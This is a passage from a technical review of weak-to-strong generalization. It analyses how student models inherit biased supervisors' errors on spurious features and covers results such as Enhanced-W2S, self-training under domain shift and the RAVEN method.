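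The X-ray results also contain an error that can't be seen in the average. Xu and colleagues counted BiomedCLIP's answer "abnormal" as a positive for every label, including "No Finding". Students with 50 true labels and 50,000 weak ones had an AUC of 0.284 on this label, so they mostly ranked sick patients as healthier than healthy ones. Their average AUC over the 15 labels still rose from 0.532 to 0.623. Reversing BiomedCLIP's answer for "No Finding" would have been an easy fix, but finding the error required looking at the labels separately.

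### The errors a linear student inherits

Li and Cai's least-squares student shows why errors tied to a group differ from random errors. Let f be the true answer as a function of the input, and let the supervisor's answer be g = f + e, where e is its error. Any function is the sum of the closest function the student can express (P) and a remainder (Q) that is uncorrelated with everything the student can express.

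1. With enough weak labels, the student learns the part of g that it can express, Pg = Pf + Pe.
2. If the student can represent the true answer, then Pf = f, and its remaining error is Pe.
3. Because the two parts of e are uncorrelated, their mean squares add up to the supervisor's error.

Writing ‖·‖² for the mean square over all inputs, this gives

supervisor's error = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

student's error = ‖Pe‖²

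The student keeps Pe and removes Qe, much as the linear students in the SciQ experiment kept systematic errors and removed random ones. If the student cannot represent the true answer, its error also includes ‖Qf‖², the error it would make with perfect labels.

### An example with two features

Let the true label y be +1 or −1, with both values equally common, and let s be a spurious feature, also +1 or −1, that equals y in 95% of cases. The supervisor outputs s, so it is right on the whole majority group, where s = y, and wrong on the whole minority group, where s = −y. It is off by 2 in 5% of cases, so its mean squared error is 0.05 × 2² = 0.2.

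The first student has only the core feature, so its prediction has the form a·y. The average product of y and s is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, which makes the expected squared difference from the weak label 1 − 1.8a + a². This is smallest at a = 0.9, so the student predicts 0.9y, which has the right sign everywhere and a mean squared error of 0.01 against y. The other 0.19 of the supervisor's error lies outside the student's feature space.

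The second student has both features and can predict a·y + b·s. It fits the weak labels perfectly with a = 0 and b = 1, so it copies the supervisor and is wrong on every minority example. Both students would learn y exactly from true labels, so their strong ceilings are identical. Measured by accuracy, the first student recovers the whole performance gap, but the second recovers none of it because the additional feature lets it fit the supervisor's errors.

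Suppose now that the supervisor reports y but with 5% of its labels flipped at random. Both students then learn 0.9y.

| Supervisor's errors (5% of labels) | Student with the core feature only | Student with both features |
|---|---|---|
| All on the minority group | Learns 0.9y, always right | Learns s, wrong on the whole minority group |
| At random | Learns 0.9y, always right | Learns 0.9y, always right |

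Most real supervisors get some minority examples right. Let q be the share of the minority group that the supervisor labels correctly, and suppose that its successes there depend on details the student's features don't capture. The student with both features then learns q·y + (1 − q)·s. On the minority group, where s = −y, this equals (2q − 1)·y, which has the right sign if q is above one half and the wrong sign if q is below. The student in effect takes a majority vote within the group, so a supervisor that is right on 60% of the group produces a student that is right on all of it.

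In the second case, the student amplifies the supervisor's reliance on the spurious feature, but its squared error does not show this. On the minority group, mean squared error falls from 2.4 for the supervisor to 1.44 for the student, even though accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The student's error is lower because its wrong predictions are less extreme than the supervisor's. This matters for anyone applying Li and Cai's formula to a classification task.

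The student's accuracy on the minority group also depends on how long it trains. Suppose a student represents the core feature as 2y and the spurious feature as s, so the core feature is twice as strong, and it learns from a supervisor whose labels are s. If the student starts from zero, the first small gradient descent step gives a prediction proportional to 3.6y + s, which is right on the minority group. With further training, the prediction approaches s, which is wrong on that group. This reproduces the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed. If the two features are equally strong, the first step gives a prediction proportional to 0.9y + s, which is already wrong on the minority group, so stopping early does not help.

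The formula also implies that the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. In the example, the supervisor that reports s is right 95% of the time. A supervisor with 20% random errors is right only 80% of the time, but a student with both features learns 0.6y from it and is right everywhere. Li and Cai simulated a range of supervisors and ranked them by their own accuracy and by their value to a student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they were structured. They constructed these supervisors for the comparison and leave open how often the rankings differ in practice. Unlabelled data alone is not enough to determine how much of a supervisor's error a student will inherit.

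### An easy feature that never misleads

*From Linear to Nonlinear* proves a more optimistic result for students that learn their own features. In its setup, each input has three patches: two contain signals about the label and one contains noise. Signals are either easy or hard. A hard signal can appear with a positive or a negative sign for the same label, so its contributions cancel in a linear model. The supervisor is a linear network, so it can use only the easy signals. The student is a two-layer network that can use both kinds.

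The supervisor labels nearly all inputs with an easy signal correctly. On inputs with only hard signals, any linear model is wrong exactly half the time. Every such input has an equally likely mirror image with the same label, in which the signals and the noise have the opposite sign. A linear model gives the two inputs opposite labels, so it gets exactly one of them wrong. These weak labels are effectively random and do not consistently push the student in the wrong direction.

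The student can learn hard signals from inputs that also contain easy ones, because the supervisor uses the easy signals to label those inputs correctly. In the paper's simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. A supervisor that guesses on the hard-only inputs should score 85%, and it scored 85.1%. With plenty of data and early stopping, the student came close to 100%. Its accuracy declined with longer training, probably because examples it already fits have little influence on later updates, so the mislabelled ones dominate them.

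An experiment with handwritten digits gives weaker support. The researchers dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, joined pairs of digits that were both odd or both even, and trained the networks to tell odd from even. The student scored 88.5% and its supervisor 86.4% with 1,500 images, but the student did slightly worse than its supervisor with 500. These differences are not large compared with the variation in the students' scores, which was several points between runs.

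A spurious feature differs from the easy signals because it can point to the wrong label. In the simulation, the student learns a hard signal even though the weak labels are right for only 75% of the inputs that contain it. In the example with y and s, the weak labels match the core feature in 95% of cases, but a student with both features ignores the core feature because s matches the weak labels in every case. The easy signals in the simulation are absent from the hard-only inputs, so the student cannot use them there to match the weak labels.

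Every Waterbirds image has a background that a supervisor could use as a cue. A supervisor that guessed whenever bird and background conflicted would label half of the minority group correctly, which would resemble this model, whereas one that followed the background would get nearly all of those labels wrong. Accuracy on the minority group shows which case is closer, but measuring it requires some true labels from that group.

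### Bias that more data does not remove

In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) ask whether a student approaches the truth as it gets more data. They treat a pretrained language model as a mixture of ways of responding, which they call latent concepts. The desired model uses the same concepts in different proportions. For instance, it might always answer in a persona that the pretrained model adopts only sometimes. The supervisor demonstrates the desired behaviour imperfectly.

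They model weak-to-strong training as a compromise between the pretrained model's own data and the weak labels. With squared error, fitting both is the same as fitting a weighted average of the two answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, the pretrained model tends towards 6 and the supervisor towards 13. With equal weights, more data brings the student closer to 9.5 rather than 10. Giving the pretrained model a weight of 3/7 would make the two biases cancel, but choosing that weight requires knowing the right answer.

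This is consistent with Li and Cai, whose first student does not learn its supervisor's bias because it cannot express it. In the model of Somerstep and colleagues, the student is flexible enough to fit the averaged answers closely, so it keeps most of the bias.

They prove a similar limit for label refinement, in which the strong model is given some weakly labelled examples and then writes new labels. The examples help it infer the intended concept, but it generally still assigns some probability to wrong concepts, which affect the new labels.

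Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that approaches the truth under their assumptions. It takes the concepts from the strong model and uses the weak labels only to estimate their proportions. They tested a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona, with weak labels from four smaller models. They sorted GPT-4o-mini's own responses into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak labels and fine-tuned the model on it. GPT-4o-mini adopted the persona without losing accuracy. Training it directly on the weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept the answers accurate but transferred the persona only partly. They regard the procedure as an ideal that may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

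A spurious feature could make this procedure fail too. The procedure works only if the supervisor's imperfect version of each concept is closer to that concept than to any other. Suppose the strong model contains two concepts for Waterbirds, one that labels images by bird and one that labels them by background. If the supervisor relies on the background, its labels match the bird concept in 95% of the training images and the background concept in all of them, so the procedure would choose the background concept.

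## Image benchmarks with controlled group proportions

Liu and colleagues ran weak-to-strong training on four image datasets and set the minority fraction of the supervisor's data, η_ℓ, separately from that of the student's data, η_u. They also developed a mathematical theory for regression, the prediction of numerical values, in which the student's gain usually shrinks as the two fractions move apart. If this also holds for images, collecting balanced images for the student could make the student worse when the supervisor is biased.

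### Five frozen models

The supervisors and students came from five pretrained image models:

- ResNet-18, a small convolutional network
- ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more recent convolutional network
- CLIP ViT-B/32, which learned to match images with captions
- DINOv2 ViT-L/14, which learned from images without labels
- MAE ViT-B/16, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images

Liu and colleagues trained only each model's output layer, which turns the model's features into a prediction. A student could therefore reweight its existing features but not learn new ones. In this respect it was closer to the linear students of Li and Cai than to a fully fine-tuned language model.

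Five models made ten pairs. In each pair, the stronger model was the one that did better on the task, so the roles depended on the dataset. For example, CLIP supervised DINOv2 on Waterbirds but was its student on a dataset of faces.

### Four datasets

Besides Waterbirds, the experiments used three datasets.

BFFHQ consists of photographs of faces in which nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. The minority group, young men and old women, makes up 96 of the 19,200 images in the original proportions.

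Liu and colleagues built the BG-COCO dataset by combining cats and dogs from one public collection with scenes from another. Most cats appear in living rooms or dining rooms, and most dogs appear in parks.

ImageNet-9 has nine classes, including dogs, insects, fish and musical instruments. In one version, each object's background comes from another image of the same class. In the other, the background is random.

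Liu and colleagues divided each dataset into an imbalanced pool, a balanced pool and a balanced test set.

| Dataset | Imbalanced pool | Minority share in that pool | Balanced pool | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 5% | 7,216 | 1,804 |
| BFFHQ | 19,200 | 0.5% | 3,160 | 792 |
| BG-COCO | 4,000 | 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-9 | 4,050 | 0% | 3,240 | 810 |

For ImageNet-9, "balanced" means only that the background carries no information about the object. Liu and colleagues count this as a minority fraction of one half, which is what it would be with two classes. But with nine equally common kinds of background, a randomly chosen background would come from the wrong class about eight times in nine. The dataset also has no clearly defined worst group, so they report only average accuracy for it.

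Liu and colleagues trained a biased supervisor on the imbalanced pool and a balanced supervisor on the balanced pool. They then varied η_u by mixing images from the two pools, while keeping the student's total number of images fixed. With a balanced supervisor, η_u could reach only 0.23 on BFFHQ and 0.4 on ImageNet-9 because there were too few minority images, but it could reach 0.5 on the other two datasets.

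### Balancing the student's data

Adding minority images to the student's data nearly always increased the gain when the supervisor was balanced, but usually reduced it when the supervisor was biased. The table shows how many of the ten pairs on each dataset followed this pattern when comparing the lowest and highest η_u.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: average gain rose | Balanced supervisor: worst-group gain rose | Biased supervisor: average gain fell | Biased supervisor: worst-group gain fell |
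|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

The supervisor's training data, its accuracy, and the test set stay the same as η_u varies, so any fall in the gain is an equal fall in the student's accuracy. In most pairs, then, a student with a biased supervisor did worse on a balanced test set after training on balanced images than on heavily imbalanced ones. It usually did worse on the worst group too, even though the balanced images included far more from the minority.

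When both fractions were low, the students of biased supervisors still beat their supervisors on all four datasets, averaged over the pairs. But those supervisors were weak on the minority, so a student could improve on its supervisor by a lot and still fail on many minority images.

### How balanced images can mislead

Balancing the groups is a standard remedy for spurious features when the labels are correct. A weak supervisor's labels are less reliable, and a biased supervisor makes most of its mistakes on the images that balancing adds.

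An invented example with 4,000 unlabelled bird images shows the effect. The biased supervisor correctly labels 97% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group, while the balanced supervisor correctly labels 90% of each. A wrong label on a minority image matches the background, so one can count how many weak labels match the bird and how many match the background.

| Supervisor | Minority fraction | Labels that fit the bird | Labels that fit the background |
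|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 5% | 3,766 | 3,806 |
| Biased | 50% | 2,740 | 3,140 |
| Balanced | 5% | 3,600 | 3,440 |
| Balanced | 50% | 3,600 | 2,000 |

With the balanced supervisor, adding minority images weakens the link between label and background but not the link between label and bird. With the biased supervisor, the background predicts the labels slightly better than the bird does when 5% of images are from minority groups, and much better at 50%. The share of wrong labels also rises, from about 6% to 32%. A student whose pretrained features favour the bird might still rely on the bird when trained on the labels at 5%, but switch to the background at 50%.

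The example depends on the supervisor being wrong about most of the minority group. If it were right on 60% of that group instead of 40%, the bird would match 40 more labels than the background when the minority group is 5% of the data, and 400 more when it is 50%. The share of wrong labels would still rise, from about 5% to 22%, so balancing the groups would make the signal clearer but also add noise. This may be why some pairs went against the trend, but testing it would require the supervisor's accuracy on the minority group for each pair.

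Minority data can fail to help even when the labels are true. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, analysed small neural networks that learn from several groups of examples, each a Gaussian cloud. Increasing the training share of the group with the largest spread worsens their error bounds, including the bound for that group, while increasing the share of the group with the smallest spread improves them. Both results assume that the groups are otherwise comparable. This effect is unlikely to be the main reason gains fell on the image benchmarks, because images from the same pools helped students when a balanced supervisor supplied the labels.

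### How much the counts can bear

The evidence is stronger for the first half of the pattern than for the second. With a balanced supervisor, the gain rose in 36 of 40 comparisons on average accuracy and in 29 of 30 on the worst group. With a biased supervisor, it fell in 32 of 40 and 22 of 30. If the gain were equally likely to rise or fall for each pair, it would fall in at least seven of ten pairs about 17% of the time, and in at least eight of ten about 5% of the time. A count of seven or eight in a single dataset is therefore weak evidence, and the support comes mostly from the agreement between datasets.

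The ten pairs are also less independent than ten coin tosses, since they come from only five models and share one test set per dataset. An oddity in DINOv2's features would affect four pairs at once. A count also includes only the direction of each change, so a drop of a tenth of a point counts as much as a drop of five points.

In the Waterbirds dataset, the pools also differ in class proportions. Waterbirds make up 23% of the imbalanced pool but half of the balanced pool and the test set. If Liu and colleagues drew images at random from these pools, raising η_u also brought the class proportions in the student's training data closer to those of the test set. This could explain some of the improvement with a balanced supervisor, but it can't explain the decline with a biased supervisor, where better class proportions should have helped. The other three datasets don't have this problem because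 every pool contains equal numbers of each class.

Liu and colleagues point out that people usually can't change the supervisor's minority fraction but can often choose which unlabelled images to collect. Taken literally, their results imply that someone with a biased supervisor should collect equally biased images. That makes sense only if neither a better supervisor nor better labels for the minority images are available, because the balanced images are harmful only when combined with their weak labels.

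### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for the two mismatched settings, in which one model's data is imbalanced and the other's is balanced. Their method, Enhanced-W2S, adds a second round of training.

1. Train the student on all the weak labels in the ordinary way.
2. Rank the unlabelled images by the student's confidence and keep only the most confident share. Confidence here means low entropy, that is, the student puts nearly all its probability on one answer, whether or not this answer matches the weak label.
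3. Retrain the student on the images that remain. The targets are still the supervisor's labels, but the training objective changes from cross-entropy to generalized cross-entropy.

If π is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, the new objective is

L = (1 − π^q) / q

The parameter q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy, −log π, which grows without limit as π approaches 0. At q = 1, the loss is 1 − π. For values in between, the loss on any one example is at most 1/q.

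Suppose the student gives the weak label a probability π of only 0.05. Cross-entropy assigns a loss of 3.0, and generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 assigns about 1.25. The gradient of generalized cross-entropy is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by π^q, which is 0.12 for this label and 0.93 for a label with a probability of 0.9. The student therefore learns mostly from labels it already finds plausible, and a weak label that contradicts a confident student has little influence.

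Like the auxiliary confidence loss, generalized cross-entropy can backfire if the student relies on the background. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers saw it amplify bias on datasets with true labels and a spurious feature. They argue that their use differs because they apply it to weak labels, and only on the confident subset.

### Size of the improvement

Liu and colleagues compared the retrained students with ordinary weak-to-strong students in both mismatched settings. They excluded five combinations of pair and dataset in which the supervisor and the student did not keep the same order of strength, leaving 35 combinations and 70 results. The retrained students had higher average accuracy in 67 of the 70.

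The table gives the mean improvements. They are relative, so an improvement of 32% could mean a rise from 50% to 66%.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, imbalanced images: average | Balanced supervisor, imbalanced images: worst group | Biased supervisor, balanced images: average | Biased supervisor, balanced images: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.32% | 10.12% | 7.72% | 32.15% |
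| BFFHQ | 5.52% | 4.06% | 3.12% | 3.57% |
| BG-COCO | 10.51% | 11.76% | 4.50% | 3.71% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.23% | – | 11.23% | – |

Across both settings, average accuracy improved by 7.02% on Waterbirds, 4.32% on BFFHQ, 7.50% on BG-COCO and 11.73% on ImageNet-9. Worst-group accuracy improved by 21.14% on Waterbirds, 3.81% on BFFHQ and 7.73% on BG-COCO. The large worst-group gain on Waterbirds came mostly from the students of biased supervisors. On BFFHQ and BG-COCO, the worst group improved by about as much as the average.

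The model MAE strongly affects these means. On ImageNet-9, the pairs that include MAE improved by about 19% on average and the others by about 6%. All three negative results also involve MAE: −3.52% with DINOv2 and −3.07% with ConvNeXt on BG-COCO, and −1.37% with CLIP on BFFHQ. In each, the supervisor was biased and the student's images were balanced.

These figures compare one student with another, so they do not show how often the retrained student also beat its supervisor, the usual test of weak-to-strong training. Liu and colleagues plot the supervisor's worst-group accuracy beside that of both students, but only for the pair of CLIP and DINOv2.

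### Which part of the method matters

Liu and colleagues removed the two parts of the method one at a time to measure the effect of each. In one variant they used ordinary cross-entropy, and in the other they retrained on all the images. The table shows the drop in average and worst-group accuracy from each change, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: ordinary cross-entropy | Balanced supervisor: all images | Biased supervisor: ordinary cross-entropy | Biased supervisor: all images |
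|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.27 / 5.15 | 2.79 / 3.57 | 1.00 / 2.39 | 4.84 / 8.58 |
| BFFHQ | 3.51 / 4.34 | 2.77 / 2.75 | 0.46 / 1.90 | 2.69 / 3.73 |
| BG-COCO | 3.41 / 3.79 | 4.97 / 6.26 | 0.52 / 1.46 | 3.37 / 5.44 |
| ImageNet-9 | 1.00 / – | 4.51 / – | 0.51 / – | 5.08 / – |

Selecting confident images and changing the objective both helped everywhere. Liu and colleagues conclude that selection matters more when the supervisor is biased, because it then removes minority images with bad labels. This is true relative to the change of objective, but selection improved average accuracy by nearly the same amount in both settings, about 4.0 points with a biased supervisor and 3.8 with a balanced one. The gain from the new objective varied more, from 0.6 points with a biased supervisor to 2.8 with a balanced one. On the worst group, selection did add more when the supervisor was biased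 (5.9 points against 4.2), but this difference comes mainly from Waterbirds and was reversed on BG-COCO.

Generalized cross-entropy may have had only a small effect with a biased supervisor because selection had already left few wrong labels for it to discount. In that setting, the supervisor and the student were both right on nearly all of the images where the student was most confident.

### Why discarding minority images can help the minority

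With a biased supervisor and balanced images, the student's most confident predictions were almost all on majority images. Retraining on them removes much of the minority group from the training data, and yet worst-group accuracy rose. (Some minority images remain if the method keeps a large share. Only half the images belong to the majority, so keeping 60% of them leaves at least one minority image in six.)

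Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Discarding minority images lowers η_u, bringing it closer to the supervisor's η_ℓ, which should help according to their theory. They also suggest that confident predictions occur on images that show all the relevant features clearly, which would keep the student from relying too much on any one feature.

A simpler explanation is that a misleading label can be worse than no label. The student in the earlier example represents the core feature as 2y and the spurious feature as s, and learns by least squares, starting from zero.

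- If it trains on both groups, and the supervisor is right on 40% of the minority, it ends up with 0.4y + 0.6s. On the minority group, where s = −y, this equals −0.2y, so the student is wrong on every example.
- If it trains on the majority group alone, y and s are always equal, and the labels cannot tell them apart. The student splits the weight in proportion to the squared strengths of the features, 4 to 1, and ends up with 0.8y + 0.2s. On the minority group this equals 0.6y, which is always right.

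The student gets the minority right in the second case because its pretraining made the bird the stronger feature. The majority labels fit both the bird and the background, so the student relies mostly on the stronger of the two. If the background were stronger by the same factor, the student would learn 0.2y + 0.8s and get the whole minority group wrong. Discarding minority images would then be a mistake whenever the supervisor labels more than half of them correctly.

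In this example, the student also has to be trained from scratch. A student that already predicts 0.4y + 0.6s fits every majority image perfectly, so further least-squares training on those images would not change it.

The better match between η_u and η_ℓ cannot fully explain the improvement, because selection also helped in the opposite setting, where the supervisor is balanced and the student's images are not. Discarding minority images there would push the two fractions further apart. The clearest case is ImageNet-9, whose imbalanced pool contains no minority images. Selection therefore cannot change η_u, but it still added 4.51 points. Selection most likely helps in both settings because high-confidence images have more accurate labels. If so, part of the method's success has little to do with spurious features.

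The idea conflicts with much of the work on group robustness. *Just Train Twice*, for instance, gives extra weight to suspected minority examples, which it identifies by a model's errors. This is reasonable when the labels are true. But when the labels come from a biased supervisor, the student's apparent errors include minority images that the student classified correctly and the supervisor did not. Giving these images extra weight would teach the student the supervisor's mistake.

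### Comparison with the auxiliary confidence loss

On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also tried the auxiliary confidence loss from the first weak-to-strong experiments, with four different weights on the student's own predictions. They report how much larger the relative improvement was, on average, with their own method than with the confidence loss. Subtracting this difference from their method's average improvement gives an estimate for the confidence loss, if both averages cover the same pairs.

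| Setting | Accuracy | Enhanced-W2S | Difference | Auxiliary confidence loss (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced supervisor, imbalanced images | Average | 6.32% | 5.22 | 1.10% |
| Balanced supervisor, imbalanced images | Worst group | 10.12% | 3.88 | 6.24% |
| Biased supervisor, balanced images | Average | 7.72% | 5.90 | 1.82% |
| Biased supervisor, balanced images | Worst group | 32.15% | 3.41 | 28.74% |

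Enhanced-W2S scores higher in every row. In the last row, however, the older method achieved almost nine tenths as much improvement on the worst group without discarding any images. On Waterbirds, the confidence loss evidently did not make the students rely more on the background, though it could have. This is presumably because most of these students recognise birds well enough to give better answers than the supervisor on the minority group. Discarding minority images depends on the same condition, so the two methods may fail on the same students.

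The comparison is somewhat uneven. Liu and colleagues tried four settings for the confidence loss, but nine for Enhanced-W2S with a biased supervisor and 14 with a balanced one. A method with more settings has more chances to score well, especially when the choice of setting depends on few images.

### Tuning without group labels

Liu and colleagues call their method "group-label-free". The student ranks images by its own confidence and learns from the supervisor's labels, so the training steps do not require anyone to identify which images belong to the minority group.

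The method needs a value for q and a share of the images to keep, and Liu and colleagues chose both by grid search. They considered shares from 20% to 100% and q values of 0, 0.2 and 0.7, where 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. The only validation data they describe is a fifth of the test set, which they set aside "when required". It has true labels and equal numbers from each group. If the grid search used these images, the method as tested depended on group information, because assembling a balanced set requires knowing which group each image belongs to.

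A fifth of the Waterbirds test set is about 360 images, including about 90 of waterbirds on land, while the imbalanced training pool has only 56 such images. Someone with 360 balanced and correctly labelled images could also train the student's output layer on them directly. Comparing the method with this simple alternative would show whether the weak labels and the second round of training are worth the effort.

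The search also relied on knowledge of the groups. When the supervisor was biased and the images were balanced, Liu and colleagues considered keeping at most 60% of the images, so that the selection would favour the majority group. To do the same, a practitioner would have to know which of the two settings applies. The limit may also have contributed to the three negative results, which all occurred in this setting, because it ruled out larger shares even where they would have worked better.

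Tuning on weak labels would avoid the need for true ones. EleutherAI did this in its language experiments, where it stopped training based on how well the student ranked a validation set of weak predictions. When the supervisor is biased, however, weak labels are a poor guide to both the right settings and the right stopping point. The main open question for anyone who wants to use Enhanced-W2S is how well it works with settings fixed in advance or tuned without balanced true labels.

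### Other models and tasks

All the students in these experiments were image models with frozen features. Full fine-tuning could improve or worsen the results. A student that can alter its features might learn to separate bird from background more cleanly, or it might learn features that better reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. Liu and colleagues list training without frozen features as future work.

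Research on language models does not yet fill the gap. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with methods such as Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It studied spurious features in the training data itself, and no weaker model supplied the labels.

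The datasets also limit how far the results generalize. Liu and colleagues chose benchmarks close to the models' pretraining data because a student needs useful features to improve on its supervisor. Images of birds, faces, cats and dogs meet this condition, but the medical and driving data that motivate the work may not. A student with poor features for the core task is less able to overcome misleading labels.

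## Unlabelled data from a different distribution

In self-training, a classifier labels new data and then trains on those labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) proved in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that this can remove the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature if that feature is unrelated to the label in the new data. They advise practitioners to collect large and diverse unlabelled datasets for this purpose. Their result seems to contradict the later finding that balanced images can harm the student of a biased supervisor.

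### One step of self-training

The classifier computes a score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, where x₁ stands for the core features and x₂ for the spurious ones, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. In the labelled data, x₂ correlates with the label, so the classifier learns to use it. In the new data, x₂ is Gaussian noise, independent of both x₁ and the label. Training then repeats three steps:

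1. The classifier labels the new examples.
2. A gradient step makes it more confident in these labels. The loss on an example with score t is exp(−|t|), which is smaller for more confident predictions.
3. The algorithm rescales the weights to a fixed length.

A simplified example shows why w₂ shrinks even though the procedure doesn't penalise it directly. In this example, the core feature equals the true label y, and the spurious feature s is +1 or −1 and agrees with y half the time. The first classifier's score is 2y + s, which has magnitude 3 where s agrees with y and 1 where it disagrees. The score has the same sign as y in both cases, so every label it assigns is correct.

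The gradient is proportional to the loss, which is about 0.05 for a score of size 3 and 0.37 for a score of size 1. The step is therefore dominated by the examples where s disagrees with y, and reducing the weight on s makes the classifier more confident on them. With a step size of 1, the core weight rises from 2 to 2.21 and the spurious weight falls from 1 to 0.84. The ratio of spurious to core weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38, and further steps bring it towards zero.

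If the first classifier's score is y + 2s instead, the same step increases the classifier's reliance on s. Where s disagrees with y, the score now has the sign of s, so the classifier labels these examples wrongly and then trains on those wrong labels. The spurious weight rises from 2 to 2.21, and the core weight falls from 1 to 0.84.

### When the first classifier is good enough

The proof by Chen and colleagues therefore needs conditions on both the data and the first classifier:

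- The core features form well-separated clusters, each with a single peak that is neither too wide nor too narrow.
- The core weights have a length of at least 1/2, where all the weights together have length 1.
- The spurious part of the score has a variance of at most about 0.03, and less for some distributions.
- The classifier's average loss on the new data is already low.

Under these conditions, the spurious weight falls below any chosen value ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε).

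High accuracy is not enough by itself, because a few uncertain examples can outweigh many confident ones. Suppose the core feature contributes 10 to the size of the score in 95% of the new examples and nothing in the other 5%, while the spurious feature always adds or subtracts 1. This classifier is right 97.5% of the time. But the confident examples produce almost no gradient, so the uncertain 5% push the spurious weight up more than 300 times as strongly as the confident examples push it down. The condition on the clusters rules out such data by requiring a gradual transition between confident and uncertain examples.

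Chen and colleagues tested self-training on handwritten digits, which they coloured to create a spurious feature, and on CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues also used. The table gives accuracy on the new data.

| Task | Spurious feature in the labelled data | Before self-training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in CelebA | Hair colour, in all photographs | 81% | 88% |
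| Ten digits | Colour, in 95% of images | 82% | 91% |
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Colour, in 80% of images | 94% | 96% |
| Ten digits | Colour, in 97% of images | 72% | 67% |

The last row shows the failure that the theory predicts when the first classifier is poor. This classifier's 98% accuracy on held-out images with the original colours did not reveal the problem, but a small sample of true labels from the new data would have.

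The CelebA experiment fits the theory less closely. Its labelled photographs showed only blond men and non-blond women, while the 57,000 unlabelled ones had the dataset's usual proportions, in which blond men are rare. Hair colour was therefore correlated with gender in the opposite direction in the unlabelled data, rather than independent of it. The photographs that the classifier got right only after self-training were mostly of blond women, non-blond men and people with hats or unusual hairstyles, which suggests that it came to rely less on hair colour.

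Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism more closely on the two-class digit task by recolouring each of 10,000 test images 1,000 times and measuring how much the prediction depended on colour. On 9,251 images, self-training changed the predictions as expected. The average prediction favoured the same class with more confidence, and colour had less effect. Across all 10,000 images, self-training corrected 349 errors and introduced 86.

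### Supervisors trained on other data

A weak supervisor may have been trained on data unlike its student's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained supervisors on one distribution and trained and tested the students on another.

Their first experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 19 kinds of image corruption, such as blur, noise and fog. AlexNet supervised a much stronger network, DINO ResNet-50. The PGR was 0.74 on clean images and usually far lower on corrupted ones. Averaged over two ways of preparing the supervisor, it was negative for 11 of the 19 corruptions.

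Less accurate labels probably explain much of this drop. With the original AlexNet as supervisor, the PGR was 0.44 for oversaturated colours, where AlexNet was right on 46% of images, and −0.09 for glass blur, where it was right on 11%. The negative values also correspond to small losses, since even with glass blur the student scored less than two points below its supervisor.

Jeon and colleagues then used three datasets with natural shifts. iWildCam contains animal photographs from automatic cameras, and the student's images came from new locations. Camelyon17 contains tissue images, and the shift is between hospitals. FMoW contains satellite images, and the shift is between time periods. AlexNet supervised a larger DINO model. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes ImageNet as the case without a shift.

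| Dataset | Supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of three, equal weights | Student of three, learned weights | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| FMoW | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| ImageNet | 54.9 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 74.5 |

With one supervisor, the student gained about 12 points on ImageNet but only 3 on iWildCam and 1 on Camelyon17, and it lost half a point on FMoW. The strong ceilings show that the larger model could learn these tasks well from true labels.

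Results on text were mixed. For Amazon reviews, switching to new reviewers lowered the PGR from 0.31 to 0.11 with Llama models and from 0.53 to 0.30 with Qwen models. For chat preferences, supervisors trained on helpfulness were nearly as useful for teaching harmlessness as supervisors trained on harmlessness (PGR 0.22 against 0.23). However, the student had three times as much data in the shifted setting, which may hide part of the shift's effect.

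These shifts are broader than a change in one spurious feature. A fixed camera photographs the same background every time, so an iWildCam supervisor may well have learned to associate certain animals with certain backgrounds. But new locations also differ in lighting and species mix, and the experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

### Learning which supervisor to trust

The learned weights in the table come from a method called RAVEN, which trains the student on a weighted average of several supervisors' predictions. RAVEN adjusts these weights during training but keeps the supervisors fixed.

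RAVEN begins with the examples on which all supervisors agree, and gives every supervisor the same weight. After this warm-up, which takes between 10% and 50% of the training, it uses all the examples and alternates between updating the student and updating the weights. While the student is held fixed, the loss is

L = θ₁C₁ + θ₂C₂ + … + θ_M C_M

Here θᵢ is the weight of supervisor i, the weights add up to 1, and Cᵢ measures how far supervisor i disagrees with the student. Lowering L moves weight to the supervisor that the student agrees with most. The student first learns from the supervisors' average prediction. Jeon and colleagues assume that this average resembles the best supervisor's prediction, and use this to explain why the weight tends to move to the best supervisor.

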